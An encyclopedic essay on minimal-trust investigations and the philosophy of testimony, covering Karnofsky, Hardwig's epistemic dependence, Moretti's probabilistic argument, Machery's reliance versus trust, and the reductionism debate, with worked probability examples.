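# Minimal-trust investigation: how much belief can rest on trusting others, and how to check it

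## What is a minimal-trust investigation?

A minimal-trust investigation is an inquiry in which someone stops relying on other people's judgments about one claim and works through the case for and against it, ideally until they can keep up with experts on that point. Holden Karnofsky named the practice in *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021). Much of his experience with such inquiries comes from GiveWell, an organisation he co-founded that researches which charities do the most good with their money. The subject is part of epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what justifies belief.

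Karnofsky starts from two beliefs of his own. He brushes his teeth twice a day, although he has never read a study on brushing, has never tried going without, and has no idea what toothpaste contains. He does it almost entirely because reasonable-seeming people think it is worth doing. On climate change, he has read arguments on both sides, but he still could not explain how climatologists' models work or what exactly is wrong with the sceptics' various points. His belief comes mostly from noticing who stands on each side and how they argue. Even the simple points he finds compelling are second-hand. For example, he believes that an enclosed space warms up if you add carbon dioxide to it, and he nearly added that greenhouses work this way before realising that they don't. He has never checked the claim about carbon dioxide beyond noticing that nobody seems to dispute it.

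He thinks it completely reasonable to form most beliefs by trusting others, and sees no real alternative. He says 99% of his beliefs rest on some form of trust, though the number is more a figure of speech than a measurement. He reserves minimal-trust investigations for occasional exceptions.

Karnofsky stresses that a minimal-trust investigation requires much more work than taking a class, or reading both sides of a debate and thinking about them. His climate example suggests that this is because a person who reads two opposed advocates can compare their arguments, but usually trusts them on what the instruments recorded, what a study did, or what the other side wrote. An investigator checks those things too. Karnofsky describes a mix of building an understanding from the ground up and tracing disagreements back to primary sources. In medicine or economics, this has meant reading the original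 studies in full, thinking of ways they might be misleading, and looking for details the papers leave out. He believes that formal education almost never gets people to do this, though some jobs do, and that reading someone else's write-up of an investigation is no substitute for doing one.

### What the work is supposed to buy

Settling one claim cannot be the main benefit of so much work, because nearly everything else a person believes will still rest on trust. Karnofsky claims two benefits. One is a better sense of what, whom and when to trust, which brings his views closer to those he would hold if he could understand everything for himself. For instance, after investigating several social-science questions, he now expects selection bias nearly everywhere, including in studies he has not examined. People who eat a lot of vegetables do well in many ways, but they also tend to do many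 other things that people are supposed to do, so the vegetables may explain little of the difference. He also looks for people who reason well about the small part of a subject that he has studied closely, and then trusts them on other parts of it.

The other benefit is a reminder of how much work understanding takes. He finds that without it, people easily come to feel they understand an issue because they know a few talking points. After an investigation, they know that any view they hold rests either on a huge amount of work or on trusting someone else.

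The evidence for both benefits is Karnofsky's own experience, and he calls the usefulness subjective. The reminder is easier to credit, because anyone can reproduce it in a minute by trying to explain how a greenhouse works. He doesn't test whether intuitions from a few deep inquiries carry over to claims that nobody has investigated deeply, which is an empirical question. He also doesn't promise surprising conclusions. In *Learning By Writing*, a sequel about how to start such an inquiry, he reports that half the time the work ends in agreement with the experts or with conventional wisdom.

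### From under an hour to several years

When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how many hours these investigations take, Karnofsky replied that it varies hugely, especially with how open-ended the question is. The quickest kind is checking an attribution. When one person criticises another for saying something, Karnofsky finds where they supposedly said it and reads carefully enough to judge whether the criticism was fair. This can take under an hour, since he doesn't need to decide which of them is right. He finds mischaracterisation so often that he no longer trusts claims of the form "person A said X" by default, even when they include a quotation.

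Some personal medical questions have taken him a handful of hours, especially when he had researched similar topics and knew what to look for in the abstracts. He has sometimes spent ten hours or more on a single key study, and he says the researcher David Roodman often goes much deeper, for example by reproducing a study's calculations. GiveWell's early investigation of whether insecticide-treated bednets are a cheap way to prevent malaria ran over years and took at least dozens of hours, maybe hundreds. The time needed also depends on the field. In analytic philosophy, the evidence consists largely of arguments and thought experiments that readers can weigh for themselves, so a sort of minimal-trust investigation takes fairly little effort. He still wishes he had time to check every claim on a major Wikipedia page or find out how a government calculates its GDP figure.

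If a minimal-trust investigation always takes enormously more work than a class, a forty-minute check of a quotation cannot be one. William Kiely ran into the same problem when he commented on Karnofsky's claim that the vast majority of people, even in communities that prize rationality, have never done such an investigation. Kiely thought that most people in those communities had, if checking attributions counts. He agreed with Karnofsky about longer investigations and gave himself as an example. He almost always stops after a handful of hours, partly out of laziness and partly because he has no training in evaluating studies, so the work goes slowly and does not seem worth his time.

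Another commenter, AllAmericanBreakfast, worried that an "annoying fraction" of the people who adopted the term would use it to mean that they had looked at an article's citations, when it should mean a long and exhaustive look at the evidence from several angles. The commenter suggested saying "X-hour investigation" instead, and listing the sources consulted and the reasons for choosing them. This would be more useful to readers, but hours only measure effort. A statistician would learn more from six hours with a clinical trial than Kiely would.

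Karnofsky admitted that he had not defined the term tightly enough to make it hard to abuse, but thought it could still be helpful. One use he endorsed came from Michael Plant, who wanted members of the effective altruism movement to investigate one another's analyses. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument. Plant saw too much deference in it and not much criticism of received wisdom, partly because criticising respected people can look rude or ill-informed. If the practice has a name, a critic can use it to explain politely that they respect the author and wanted to get to the bottom of one question themselves.

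Because the label is so loose, a better guide to what counts is whether the investigator can keep up with experts on the question. An attribution check can meet this standard, because a careful reader with the whole text may know about as much as anyone about the narrow question of what somebody wrote. Skimming the citations of an article on heart disease falls far short of it.

### Testimony, evidence and deference

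In philosophy, *testimony* is anything that others tell us, in speech or writing, that we might believe because they say it. Weather forecasts and journal articles both count. C. A. J. Coady's influential account, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, is narrower. It requires that the statement be evidence for what it asserts and that the speaker have the competence to state it truly. Critics answer that a person who announces that humans spontaneously combust all the time has testified, even if the listener knows they are wildly unreliable on the point. The wider sense is more useful to an investigator because the speaker's competence is often in doubt. *Trust* here means believing, or acting on the assumption, that a source has good reasons for a claim.

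*First-order evidence* is the data, observations and arguments that bear directly on a claim. *Higher-order evidence* concerns who believes the claim and how reliable they are. Temperature records are first-order evidence about the climate. The agreement of climatologists is higher-order evidence, and so is everything Karnofsky noticed about who was on which side.

A stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* involves a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she checks her altitude and sees that she is at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this height get the right answer only half the time. The gauges are first-order evidence about the fuel. The altitude is higher-order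 evidence, because it is evidence about how far she can rely on her own calculation. Philosophers disagree about whether she should become less confident that she has enough fuel. They also have no agreed definition of higher-order evidence, and Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, finds the term used for at least two different things. For questions of expertise, it is enough to define it as evidence about how reliable someone's judgment is. Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, treats testimony as a source of higher-order evidence, from which the listener learns that a more or less reliable person holds the view.

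An *expert* is someone who, through training, evidence or both, is far more reliable than most people on questions in a given field. A *layperson* is anyone without that expertise on the question at hand, so most experts are laypeople on almost all questions. Levy emphasises how narrow expertise is. A historian of Renaissance Italy may know a lot about its agriculture and markets and still be unable to judge competing claims about the intellectual life of its cities.

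*Deference* means adopting an expert's view because it is the expert's view, without settling the question oneself. Philosophers disagree about how complete it should be. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's word replaces the listener's other reasons, which no longer count for or against the claim. Jennifer Lackey objects that this could justify a listener in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who declares that women are inherently inferior to men. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she would instead treat the authority's word as one very strong reason to weigh with the others. In a minimal-trust investigation, a person stops deferring on a single claim and examines the first-order evidence.

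Bayes' rule is a way of putting numbers on how far any piece of evidence, including somebody's word, should move a belief. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance that a claim is true for every four that it is false, which is a probability of 20%. The rule then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

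Suppose a reader gives a claim odds of 1 to 4 and then learns that a specialist endorses it. If the specialist endorses 90% of the true claims of this sort and 10% of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, the new odds are 9 to 4, and the new probability is 9/13, or about 69%. This good source moves the reader only to moderate belief because the claim looked unlikely to begin with. By contrast, if Aisha's mistakes fall evenly in both directions, she will radio that she has enough fuel half the time, whether or not she does. The ratio is then 1, and a listener on the ground who hears only her verdict should not change their mind. A layperson can do this arithmetic easily, but the 90% and the 10% are harder to find because they describe the reliability of someone whose work the layperson usually cannot judge.

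### The older ideal

The wish to see for oneself is much older than Karnofsky's term. Descartes made it a rule to rely on what we can clearly intuit or deduce with certainty, not on what other people have thought. Locke held that we can no more know through other people's understandings than see through their eyes. He was an early Fellow of the Royal Society, the scientific academy in London, which adopted the motto *Nullius in verba* in its charter of 1662. The Society takes this to mean "take nobody's word for it", and says it expresses the Fellows' determination to withstand authority and verify statements by experiment. Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?*, wrote that laziness and cowardice lead many people to let others think for them, and gave the motto of the Enlightenment as "Have the courage to use your own understanding".

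These are slogans, and the thinkers behind them held subtler views. Levy presents Descartes, Locke and Kant as advocates of self-reliance, but calls this picture a cartoon and notes that Kant in particular had a more complex view of testimony. The Royal Society gathered information by correspondence from early on and had a journal by 1665, so its Fellows took other people's word for many things. Paulson (2026), in *Nullius in verba*, remarks that the motto looks "wildly hypocritical" at first glance for a body that publishes journals and promotes lectures. In the seventeenth century, someone could at least bring a new prism or microscope to a meeting and demonstrate it, whereas modern science depends on equipment that few people will ever see. Hume, writing between Locke and Kant, called reasoning from testimony necessary to human life (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*).

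Epistemologists today accept that people can gain knowledge by being told things, and John Hardwig's 1985 paper on dependence on experts is a landmark in that literature. Levy still finds a near-consensus among them that seeing for oneself is better where one can. Outside philosophy, a cruder form of the ideal survives in the slogan "do your own research". Ellerton (2016), in *Whose word should you respect in any debate on science?*, describes the Royal Society's motto as a key argument of people who deny that the world is warming or that humans are the cause. Karnofsky's proposal is far less demanding than the motto, since it leaves almost all of a person's beliefs resting on trust, including Karnofsky's own belief in climate change.

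## Why must most beliefs rest on trust?

Karnofsky sees no real alternative to trusting other people for most of his beliefs. Philosophers still start from Hardwig's argument for this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig begins with things he believes without having any evidence himself: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can easily imagine what he would have to do to get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he can't imagine doing it for all of them.

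He argues that nobody can have the evidence for everything they believe, because "intellect is too small and life too short". A person believes a virtually endless number of things, and the amount of evidence that bears on them is enormous. Much of it is available only to people with long, specialised training.

Strictly, that conclusion is quite weak, because a person who couldn't check everything might still check most things, and Hardwig gives no figures to rule this out. Suppose a claim takes 100 hours to check, which is within the range Karnofsky gives for GiveWell's early work on bednets. Someone who spent 2,000 hours a year on this would check 20 claims a year and 800 in forty years, with no time for another job. Alexis de Tocqueville argued much as Hardwig does in a passage of *Democracy in America*, which P2P Foundation reprints in *Tocqueville on the Necessity and Desirability of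 Dogmatism*. He thought that every great philosopher believes a million things on other people's word. That figure surely wasn't an actual count, but checking a million claims would take 500 years of full-time work even at one hour each.

The estimate of 100 hours per claim may be too pessimistic, because related claims take similar skills to check. Someone who has learned to read clinical trials will check the tenth one much faster than the first. If the average fell to ten hours, a career would cover 8,000 claims, which is still less than 1% of Tocqueville's million.

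More time would not always help, either. Hardwig struggled badly with first-year calculus, and he suspects that he could never follow the mathematics behind his belief in relativity, however long he worked at it. Susann Wagenknecht, who observed scientists working together, distinguishes two kinds of dependence in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014). A scientist's dependence on a colleague is *opaque* if the scientist lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work or assess it properly, and *translucent* if the scientist has that expertise but hasn't used it. The limit of 800 claims would apply even to someone with the expertise to check every claim, and nobody has that much expertise.

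### Believing on someone else's evidence

If people can't have the evidence for most of their beliefs, those beliefs might seem irrational. Hardwig denies this. He considers only claims for which there is evidence, and he counts as evidence anything that helps to establish that a claim is true. When one person, B, depends on another, A, for a claim p, he describes B's position like this:

B has good grounds for thinking that A has good reasons to believe p.

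A's reasons are evidence about p, while B's reasons are about A, mainly grounds for thinking that A has done the necessary inquiry. A doesn't have to be an expert. Hardwig, for example, believes the service station attendant who checks his oil and tells him it's fine.

When A is an expert, B can lack A's evidence in four ways, each more serious than the one before. B may not have done the inquiry. B may be unable to do it, and perhaps unable ever to learn how. B may be unable to judge whether A's evidence is any good. Hardwig says he might understand studies of how the mass media affect voters, but he doesn't know enough about research methods in social science to assess them. B may not even understand the evidence, as Hardwig doesn't understand the evidence for relativity. He quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on a layperson who gets to use an observatory. This person wouldn't know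 how to work the instruments and might well wreck them before making any observations. If they did get a result that contradicted the astronomers, they could rightly assume that they had made a mistake, as students do.

Hardwig thinks B's belief can be rational even in the last of these cases. A complex culture contains far more knowledge relevant to each person's beliefs than that person could ever acquire. If believing things on other people's evidence were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture found out more, which he finds paradoxical.

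This is a good argument against a blanket ban on trusting experts, but it doesn't show that any particular act of trust is reasonable. B still needs good reasons for believing in A, and Hardwig admits that laypeople can unmask only the more obvious quacks by themselves. They can ask other experts, as when a patient asks several doctors about the local cardiologists, but then they depend on those experts as well. Hardwig later argued, in a 1991 paper, that such trust is always partly blind.

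### Ninety-nine authors and forty-seven events

Like laypeople, scientists rely on trust for much of what they use in their own work. They don't repeat one another's experiments unless an experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. Nobody would reach the research front in physics or psychology if they insisted on assessing all the evidence for themselves.

Hardwig's main example is a physics article from 1983 that is three and a half pages long and has 99 authors. They had used the Stanford Linear Accelerator to study charmed particles, which decay so quickly that physicists look for them in photographs of the tracks they leave. William Bugg, one of the 99, explained to Hardwig how the work was organised. The experiment was one of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data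 took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five regional groups, which looked at 2.5 million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 charm events. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the analysis took about 180 person-years and the whole experiment about 280, or seven forty-year careers.

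Many of the physicists on the paper would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results called for it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built or maintained the equipment. A physicist who tried to do everything alone would also have finished far too late, since Bugg expected another team to have a much better technique within three years. By 1986, physicists at the same facility had improved the apparatus and pooled the old and new data. *Lifetime cross sections and production mechanisms of charmed particles* reports 136 charm events in the pooled sample and particle lifetimes consistent with the earlier results.

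Hardwig calls this an extreme case, though not so extreme for particle physics. Of 42 articles on particles and fields that one journal published in three months of 1983, only 5 had a single author. He points out that in other fields, most footnotes citing references are appeals to authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), scientists check only some results by repeating experiments independently and accept many others on trust. They also have to trust other people's reports that a result failed to replicate.

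Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of five people, A to E, and four claims, m, n, o and p. He leaves the claims abstract, but the physics suggests an illustration:

- A, who built the cameras, knows how fine a track they can record (m).
- B, who runs the beam, knows how much light entered the chamber (n).
- C takes A's word for m, and knows that if the cameras are that good, the 47 events are genuine (o).
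- D takes B's word for n and C's word for o, and knows how to calculate from them how readily light produces charmed particles (p).
- E reads D's article and believes p.

None of these people has all the evidence for p. D understands the final calculation but has never examined the cameras or the beam, and E has examined nothing. Does anyone know that p?

Hardwig thinks we must choose between two answers. The first is that D and E know p "vicariously", without possessing the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it. This would drastically change the usual account of knowledge, on which a person who knows something has good reasons of their own for believing it. The second is that only the group knows p, which keeps the requirement that a knower must have the evidence. D and E could then say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig mentions that we could avoid both answers by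 denying that p is known at all, but we would then have to accept that most scientific research never produces knowledge.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds neither answer palatable, but in the paper he says that group knowledge may be the more palatable one, although it will trouble anyone who values intellectual autonomy. Philosophers have since defended both sides. Jeroen de Ridder, in *Epistemic Dependence and Collective Scientific Knowledge*, argues that scientific knowledge is collective when scientists depend on one another strongly enough. Uygun Tunc (2021), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, replies that accepting collective knowers is a large commitment with little clear benefit. On Tunc's view, a team can produce knowledge together, but the individuals in it are the ones who possess it.

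For someone carrying out a minimal-trust investigation, the chain matters more than the choice. The investigator hopes to keep up with the experts on one question, but even an investigator who catches up with D, an expert, will still have to take A's word about the cameras.

### Is an expert's word evidence?

The choice looks so stark partly because Hardwig makes an odd claim, that B's reasons for believing p are not evidence for p. On his view, the case for p is no stronger after B finds out that A has evidence than it was before. He adds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a truth by finding out what other people believe.

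The claim that testimony is never evidence conflicts with how most people use the word "evidence". Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, objects that if B has good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe p, then B has evidence for p. The claim is also a problem for Hardwig's own account, which says that experts get much of what they believe from other experts. If A is such an expert, A will often have no evidence either, and B will be wrong to assume that A does.

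Moretti (2015), in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, uses probability theory to show that Hardwig's claim is false in ordinary cases. Let S mean that an expert has asserted p in their role as an expert, and let K mean that the expert has evidence strong enough to support believing p. Moretti counts S as evidence for p if learning S should make a person more confident of p, that is, if Pr(p | S) > Pr(p), where Pr(p | S) is the probability of p given S.

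S can be evidence for K, and K evidence for p, without S being evidence for p. If you draw a card from an ordinary pack and learn that it is black, the probability that it is the ace of spades doubles, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. If it is the ace of spades, it is certainly an ace. Yet the probability that it is an ace stays at 1 in 13, because if the card isn't the ace of spades, learning that it is black makes an ace less likely.

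So Moretti needs an extra condition, which he takes from a theorem by Shogenji and Roche. The theorem requires that:

1. S makes K more likely: Pr(K | S) > Pr(K).
2. K makes p more likely: Pr(p | K) > Pr(p).
3. For someone who already knows whether K is true, learning S doesn't make p less likely: Pr(p | S and K) ≥ Pr(p | K), and Pr(p | S and not K) ≥ Pr(p | not K).

If all of this holds, then Pr(p | S) > Pr(p), which means that the expert's word is evidence for the claim itself.

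To see why, start from the fact that the probability of p is a weighted average:

Pr(p) = Pr(K) × Pr(p | K) + Pr(not K) × Pr(p | not K)

Suppose a reader comes across a new hypothesis about black holes and thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain astrophysicist has strong evidence for it. The reader would give the hypothesis a probability of 95% if she has such evidence and 40% if she doesn't, so its overall probability is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.51. Then the astrophysicist asserts the hypothesis, and the reader becomes 90% sure that she has strong evidence. If her assertion makes no other difference, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895.

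Moretti argues that all the conditions hold for a listener who has everyday background knowledge and doesn't know whether any expert has found good evidence for p. He limits the argument to natural science and mathematics. When a famous economist predicts a fall in share prices, the prediction could be evidence because it may help to cause the fall. He also describes an exception. Suppose you already know that an expert has strong evidence for a claim, and that she speaks up for it only when colleagues have found some weak evidence against it. Hearing her speak should then make you slightly less confident in the claim.

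Hardwig could reply that he meant the evidence available to a whole community, which doesn't grow when A tells B about it. Moretti accepts that the claim would then be true, but calls this a Pyrrhic victory because lawyers and philosophers who call an expert's testimony evidence are rarely talking about a community's total evidence. Worsnip reports in *Deference to Experts* that recent work has moved away from Hardwig's claim.

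Moretti is right about evidence, but Hardwig says in a footnote that most of his other points survive as long as B's reasons depend on A's, and they clearly do. If A has no evidence, B's confidence is misplaced, and ten more people who merely repeat what A said should not make B any more confident. An expert's word gives B higher-order evidence, but B still lacks first-order evidence. This makes the choice about knowledge less stark, because E does have some evidence for p after reading D's article. The remaining question is whether knowing p requires first-order evidence. Anyone who thinks it does must say that E knows hardly any physics and that D doesn't know much more.

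### Should a layperson ever make up their own mind?

None of this means that a person shouldn't check things. Hardwig says that with enough talent he could perhaps avoid relying on any given expert, and that he chooses where to be intellectually independent. He would end up with crude and untested beliefs only if he tried to be independent about everything. Someone with enough time and ability could investigate most individual questions, though no one could repeat Bugg's experiment alone. And the need to trust many experts doesn't show that we should trust a particular one.

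But Hardwig also makes the much stronger claim that a rational layperson ought not to make up their own mind about a matter when there is good reason to believe that expert opinion on it exists. He says they can raise objections but must let the expert dispose of them, because only someone with the expert's training can judge whether an objection is sound and relevant. They may have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still seems good to them. And if they defer to a lesser expert by mistake, that expert's opinion will still be better than theirs. Hardwig applies this to patients, who he thinks should not diagnose themselves even after reading up on the problem.

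Hardwig allows exceptions for bias and bad faith. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake for fear of losing authority, or is covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. Hardwig thinks these accusations matter more when they come from laypeople, because other experts can test a biased colleague's arguments, while a layperson can only accept or reject them. When experts disagree, he thinks laypeople should suspend belief if they can.

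These exceptions support independent judgment less than they may seem to. If a chemical company has bribed a toxicologist, you have reason to ignore what the toxicologist says about its products, but that doesn't make your own judgment about toxicology reliable.

The best case for Hardwig's strong claim is about accuracy. Worsnip explains that laypeople assess evidence less reliably than experts and tend to be overconfident. An ideal reasoner might give the expert's view a lot of weight and their own view a little. Real people would probably give their own view too much weight, so they may do better to ignore it. Lackey's example of the pastor counts against this, but Worsnip thinks such objections have less force when nearly all experts agree, because scientific truths can be very counter-intuitive. He finds complete deference most plausible when the layperson is incompetent to assess the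 evidence. For example, people without technical training make a mistake if they try to work out from climate data whether humans are warming the planet, even if they get the right answer.

That seems right about untrained people looking at raw data, but it is less convincing about someone who has spent 100 hours on one narrow question, reading the original studies and tracing disagreements to their source. Hardwig describes the layperson's own inquiry as "relatively casual and crude" and offers no evidence about more careful inquiry. How much work it takes before a person's own judgment starts to help is an empirical question. Some questions also go beyond the experts' field. Worsnip points out that an epidemiologist who knows how COVID-19 spreads has no special expertise in weighing the risk of infection against the harm of disrupting a child's education.

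Another reason to think for oneself is that independent judgments can make a group more accurate, even if its members are no better than the experts. Suppose three people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently. The majority will be right about 65% of the time. With 101 people, it will be right about 98% of the time. If everyone copies the same person, the figure stays at 60%. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which Worsnip mentions among the possible costs of widespread deference. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, also looks for a benefit to the group, after rejecting two attempts to show that thinking for oneself benefits the thinker.

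The theorem helps only if people do better than chance, and many laypeople may not on technical questions. It also gives people a reason to work out an answer themselves and share it, which they can do while still believing the experts.

### Relying on people without trusting them

Hardwig's physicists depend on one another. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) says most philosophers who study the subject think the physicists must therefore also trust one another. Trust in this literature is more than reliance, because people we trust can betray us and not just disappoint us. Scientists have to trust their colleagues not to commit fraud, do recklessly careless work or steal ideas. Peer review reduces the need for this trust, but then they have to trust the reviewers. Koskinen finds the view convincing but thinks AI poses a problem for it, because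 scientists now depend on systems that no human can fully understand and that they cannot hold responsible as they would a colleague.

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, argues that scientists don't need to trust one another. He accepts that they usually do, but he wants to show that science could continue even if this trust were often unjustified.

He defines trusting other scientists as assuming that they have good reasons for what they report. Relying on them means assuming only that they can report on the basis of good reasons and are trying to. His main example is baseball. Even the best hitters rarely succeed more than 350 times in 1,000. Ty Cobb, one of the greatest, averaged .366 over a 24-year career. A manager would be foolish to assume that a hitter will hit the ball, or to bet on it at even odds. But the manager still has to pick a team, so he picks players who can hit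 and will try to.

Machery's other example is about testimony. A lost hiker asks someone for directions, and the person answers but says they aren't sure. The hiker follows the directions because the person seems to know something and to be trying to help, but will ask again if they soon meet someone else. The hiker believes that the directions might be right, and this is enough to act on.

Reliance can be justified or unjustified. A manager who chooses players by their batting statistics is justified if the statistics indicate ability. One who consults a horoscope, as Raymond Domenech admitted doing when he managed the French football team, is not. Machery thinks scientists may likewise rely on colleagues if they go by genuine signs of competence and good intentions. These intentions don't need to be noble, since people can also try to get things right out of self-interest.

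One objection is that reliance is just trust under another name. Perhaps by "we trust scientists" we only ever meant that they are competent and doing their best. Machery doesn't want to argue about words, but he replies that people take "trust science" to mean that scientists are doing well, which is very different from saying that they often do poorly but try their best. He also thinks that in everyday English we would not say that the hiker trusted the stranger.

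This is a fair reply about ability, but it doesn't address honesty. The philosophers Koskinen describes worried mostly about betrayal, and Machery's definition of reliance already includes the assumption that the other person is trying to report on the basis of good reasons. Those philosophers could say that this assumption is what they meant by trust.

Machery's own example of fraud shows the problem. A senior scientist discovered that a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory had been making up data. She had stopped reviewing his original data after seeing his exciting first results. Machery says that she should now rely on her collaborators instead of trusting them. But relying on the researcher would also have been a mistake, because he wasn't trying to report on the basis of good reasons. Looking at the data would have protected her, and Machery does recommend this with his slogan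 "Rely on, and verify". A scientist who only thinks that a colleague might be right has more reason to check the data.

We can't rely on self-interest in place of honesty either. David Hull argued that scientists have good reason not to cheat because they could lose their reputations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this depends on cheats being caught. In 1998, Andrew Wakefield claimed to have found a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and debunking the claim took 12 years.

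The length of Hardwig's chain adds a further difficulty, because the physicists' conclusion needs every link to hold at once. A hiker, by contrast, can ask again, and a baseball manager has a whole season for good and bad days to even out. Suppose the conclusion depends on five independent links, each with a 70% chance of being sound. The chance that all five are sound is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If each link is 99% likely to be sound, the chance rises to 95%. So scientists who merely think that their colleagues might be right can keep working, but they can't be confident in a result that rests on many colleagues at once. To become confident, they would have to check the links, which takes the time and expertise that Hardwig said they lacked.

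Machery leaves the general public out of his argument, but many everyday decisions resemble the hiker's. A patient can take the tablets a doctor prescribes while thinking the diagnosis is only probably right, and go back if they don't work.

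## Do you need reasons of your own before you trust someone?

Hardwig thinks a layperson can rationally believe an expert if they have good grounds for thinking that the expert has good reasons. Philosophers disagree about where those grounds must come from, and about whether a listener always needs them. In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2016) imagines that you ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane, in Washington State. You say it must rain all the time, and she tells you that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. You have no particular evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy. Is it reasonable to believe her?

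*Non-reductionists* think you can believe what someone tells you without first having evidence of your own that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about. Their view goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, and its modern defenders include Coady and Tyler Burge. *Reductionists*, who follow Hume, think you should suspend judgment until you have that evidence. They get their name from the idea that learning from testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. You hear what someone says, remember how often such people have been right, and infer that this person is probably right too.

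Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, suggests that non-reductionists permit you to believe people unless you have reason to doubt them, while reductionists forbid you to believe people until you have reason to trust them. Both sides agree that you shouldn't believe someone who is clearly wrong, so they disagree only about cases where you have no evidence either way.

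### The right to take people at their word

Reid thought that God or nature had made people inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and had given them some sense of when not to trust a speaker. According to *Testimony and Epistemic Risk* (Freedman 2014), Reid thought that even liars tell the truth most of the time.

The best-known modern statement of the view is Burge's Acceptance Principle of 1993. According to the principle, as quoted in *Experts* (Goldman 2001), a person "is entitled to accept as true something that is presented as true" if it is "intelligible to him", "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Burge insists that this right doesn't come from experience, such as having noticed that people usually tell the truth, and that you don't need to be able to cite any such evidence.

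Under Burge's principle, a listener can reasonably believe a lie. Graham compares testimony with eyesight. A person who sees an illusion, and has no reason to suspect one, can still reasonably believe their eyes. Even if the speaker lies constantly, the listener keeps the right to believe them until something reveals the lying.

Graham grants the principle for the sake of argument, but he doesn't think Burge has shown that it follows from the nature of reason. If people's assertions are mostly true only because of contingent facts about social life, they could be mostly true in one community and mostly false in another, and believing them by default would work much better in the first. Suppose you hear 100 claims from strangers and have no evidence about any of them. If you believe them all and 90 are true, you gain 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones, while a strict reductionist gains neither.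 If only 40 are true, most of your new beliefs are false, and the reductionist's caution looks much better.

Mayo-Wilson studied this dependence on circumstances with a mathematical model of a scientific community. Each scientist tests one pill on patients. Scientists who study the same pill can share data, but the others can only ask them whether they think it works. He compared six simple rules for forming beliefs from the answers, such as accepting what an expert says or what most people seem to believe. The rules' reliability depended strongly on miscommunication and on how much the scientists talked to people outside their own field. He calls the six rules naive and knows of no philosopher who holds any of them, so the model can't show which side is right, but it gives some reason to doubt that a single rule is best everywhere.

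### Could anyone gather the evidence?

Coady's main objection to reductionism, in his 1992 book, is that nobody could meet its demands. Suppose you may believe testimony only if you have evidence that testimony is generally reliable. That evidence can't itself come from testimony, so you would have to compare what people have told you with facts you have observed yourself. You would need a large sample, including claims about history, medicine and biology, but ordinary people have observed very few of the facts needed to check such claims. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coady points out that many of us have never even seen a baby born.

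Asking other people doesn't fill the gaps. If you ask Bill to confirm what Alice said, you need to know that Bill is reliable, and if you ask Carly about Bill, you need to know that she is reliable too. Eventually you either go back to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or keep asking new people forever. Coady concludes that if reductionists were right, we would rarely or never have good reason to believe what people tell us. He thinks we obviously do, so he rejects reductionism.

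This argument is stronger than the one about lack of time because it applies even to someone who only wants to check a sample. They would still rely on reference books and laboratory reports, so most of their evidence would also rest on testimony.

Coady also argues that people couldn't communicate at all unless a good many of their beliefs were true. Even if he is right, people could communicate perfectly well while being wrong about most of medicine. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* also disputes Coady's claim that Hume wanted each person to confirm reports by their own perception, and argues that Hume's view of testimony is better than Coady's.

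Goldman thinks Coady and others may have given up on the evidence too quickly. Small children mostly hear people talk about things in front of them, such as a cat or a toy under the piano. The child can see the cat and see that the speaker is looking at it. Simon Baron-Cohen proposes that children have a special mental mechanism for working out where other people are looking. A child could therefore learn from experience that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know about.

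Goldman makes the suggestion only tentatively. He admits that children later hear many claims where they can't tell whether the speaker knows. He also mentions that babies may have to assume that adults are talking about what they can see to work out what the words mean. In that case, the child started with the assumption rather than discovering it.

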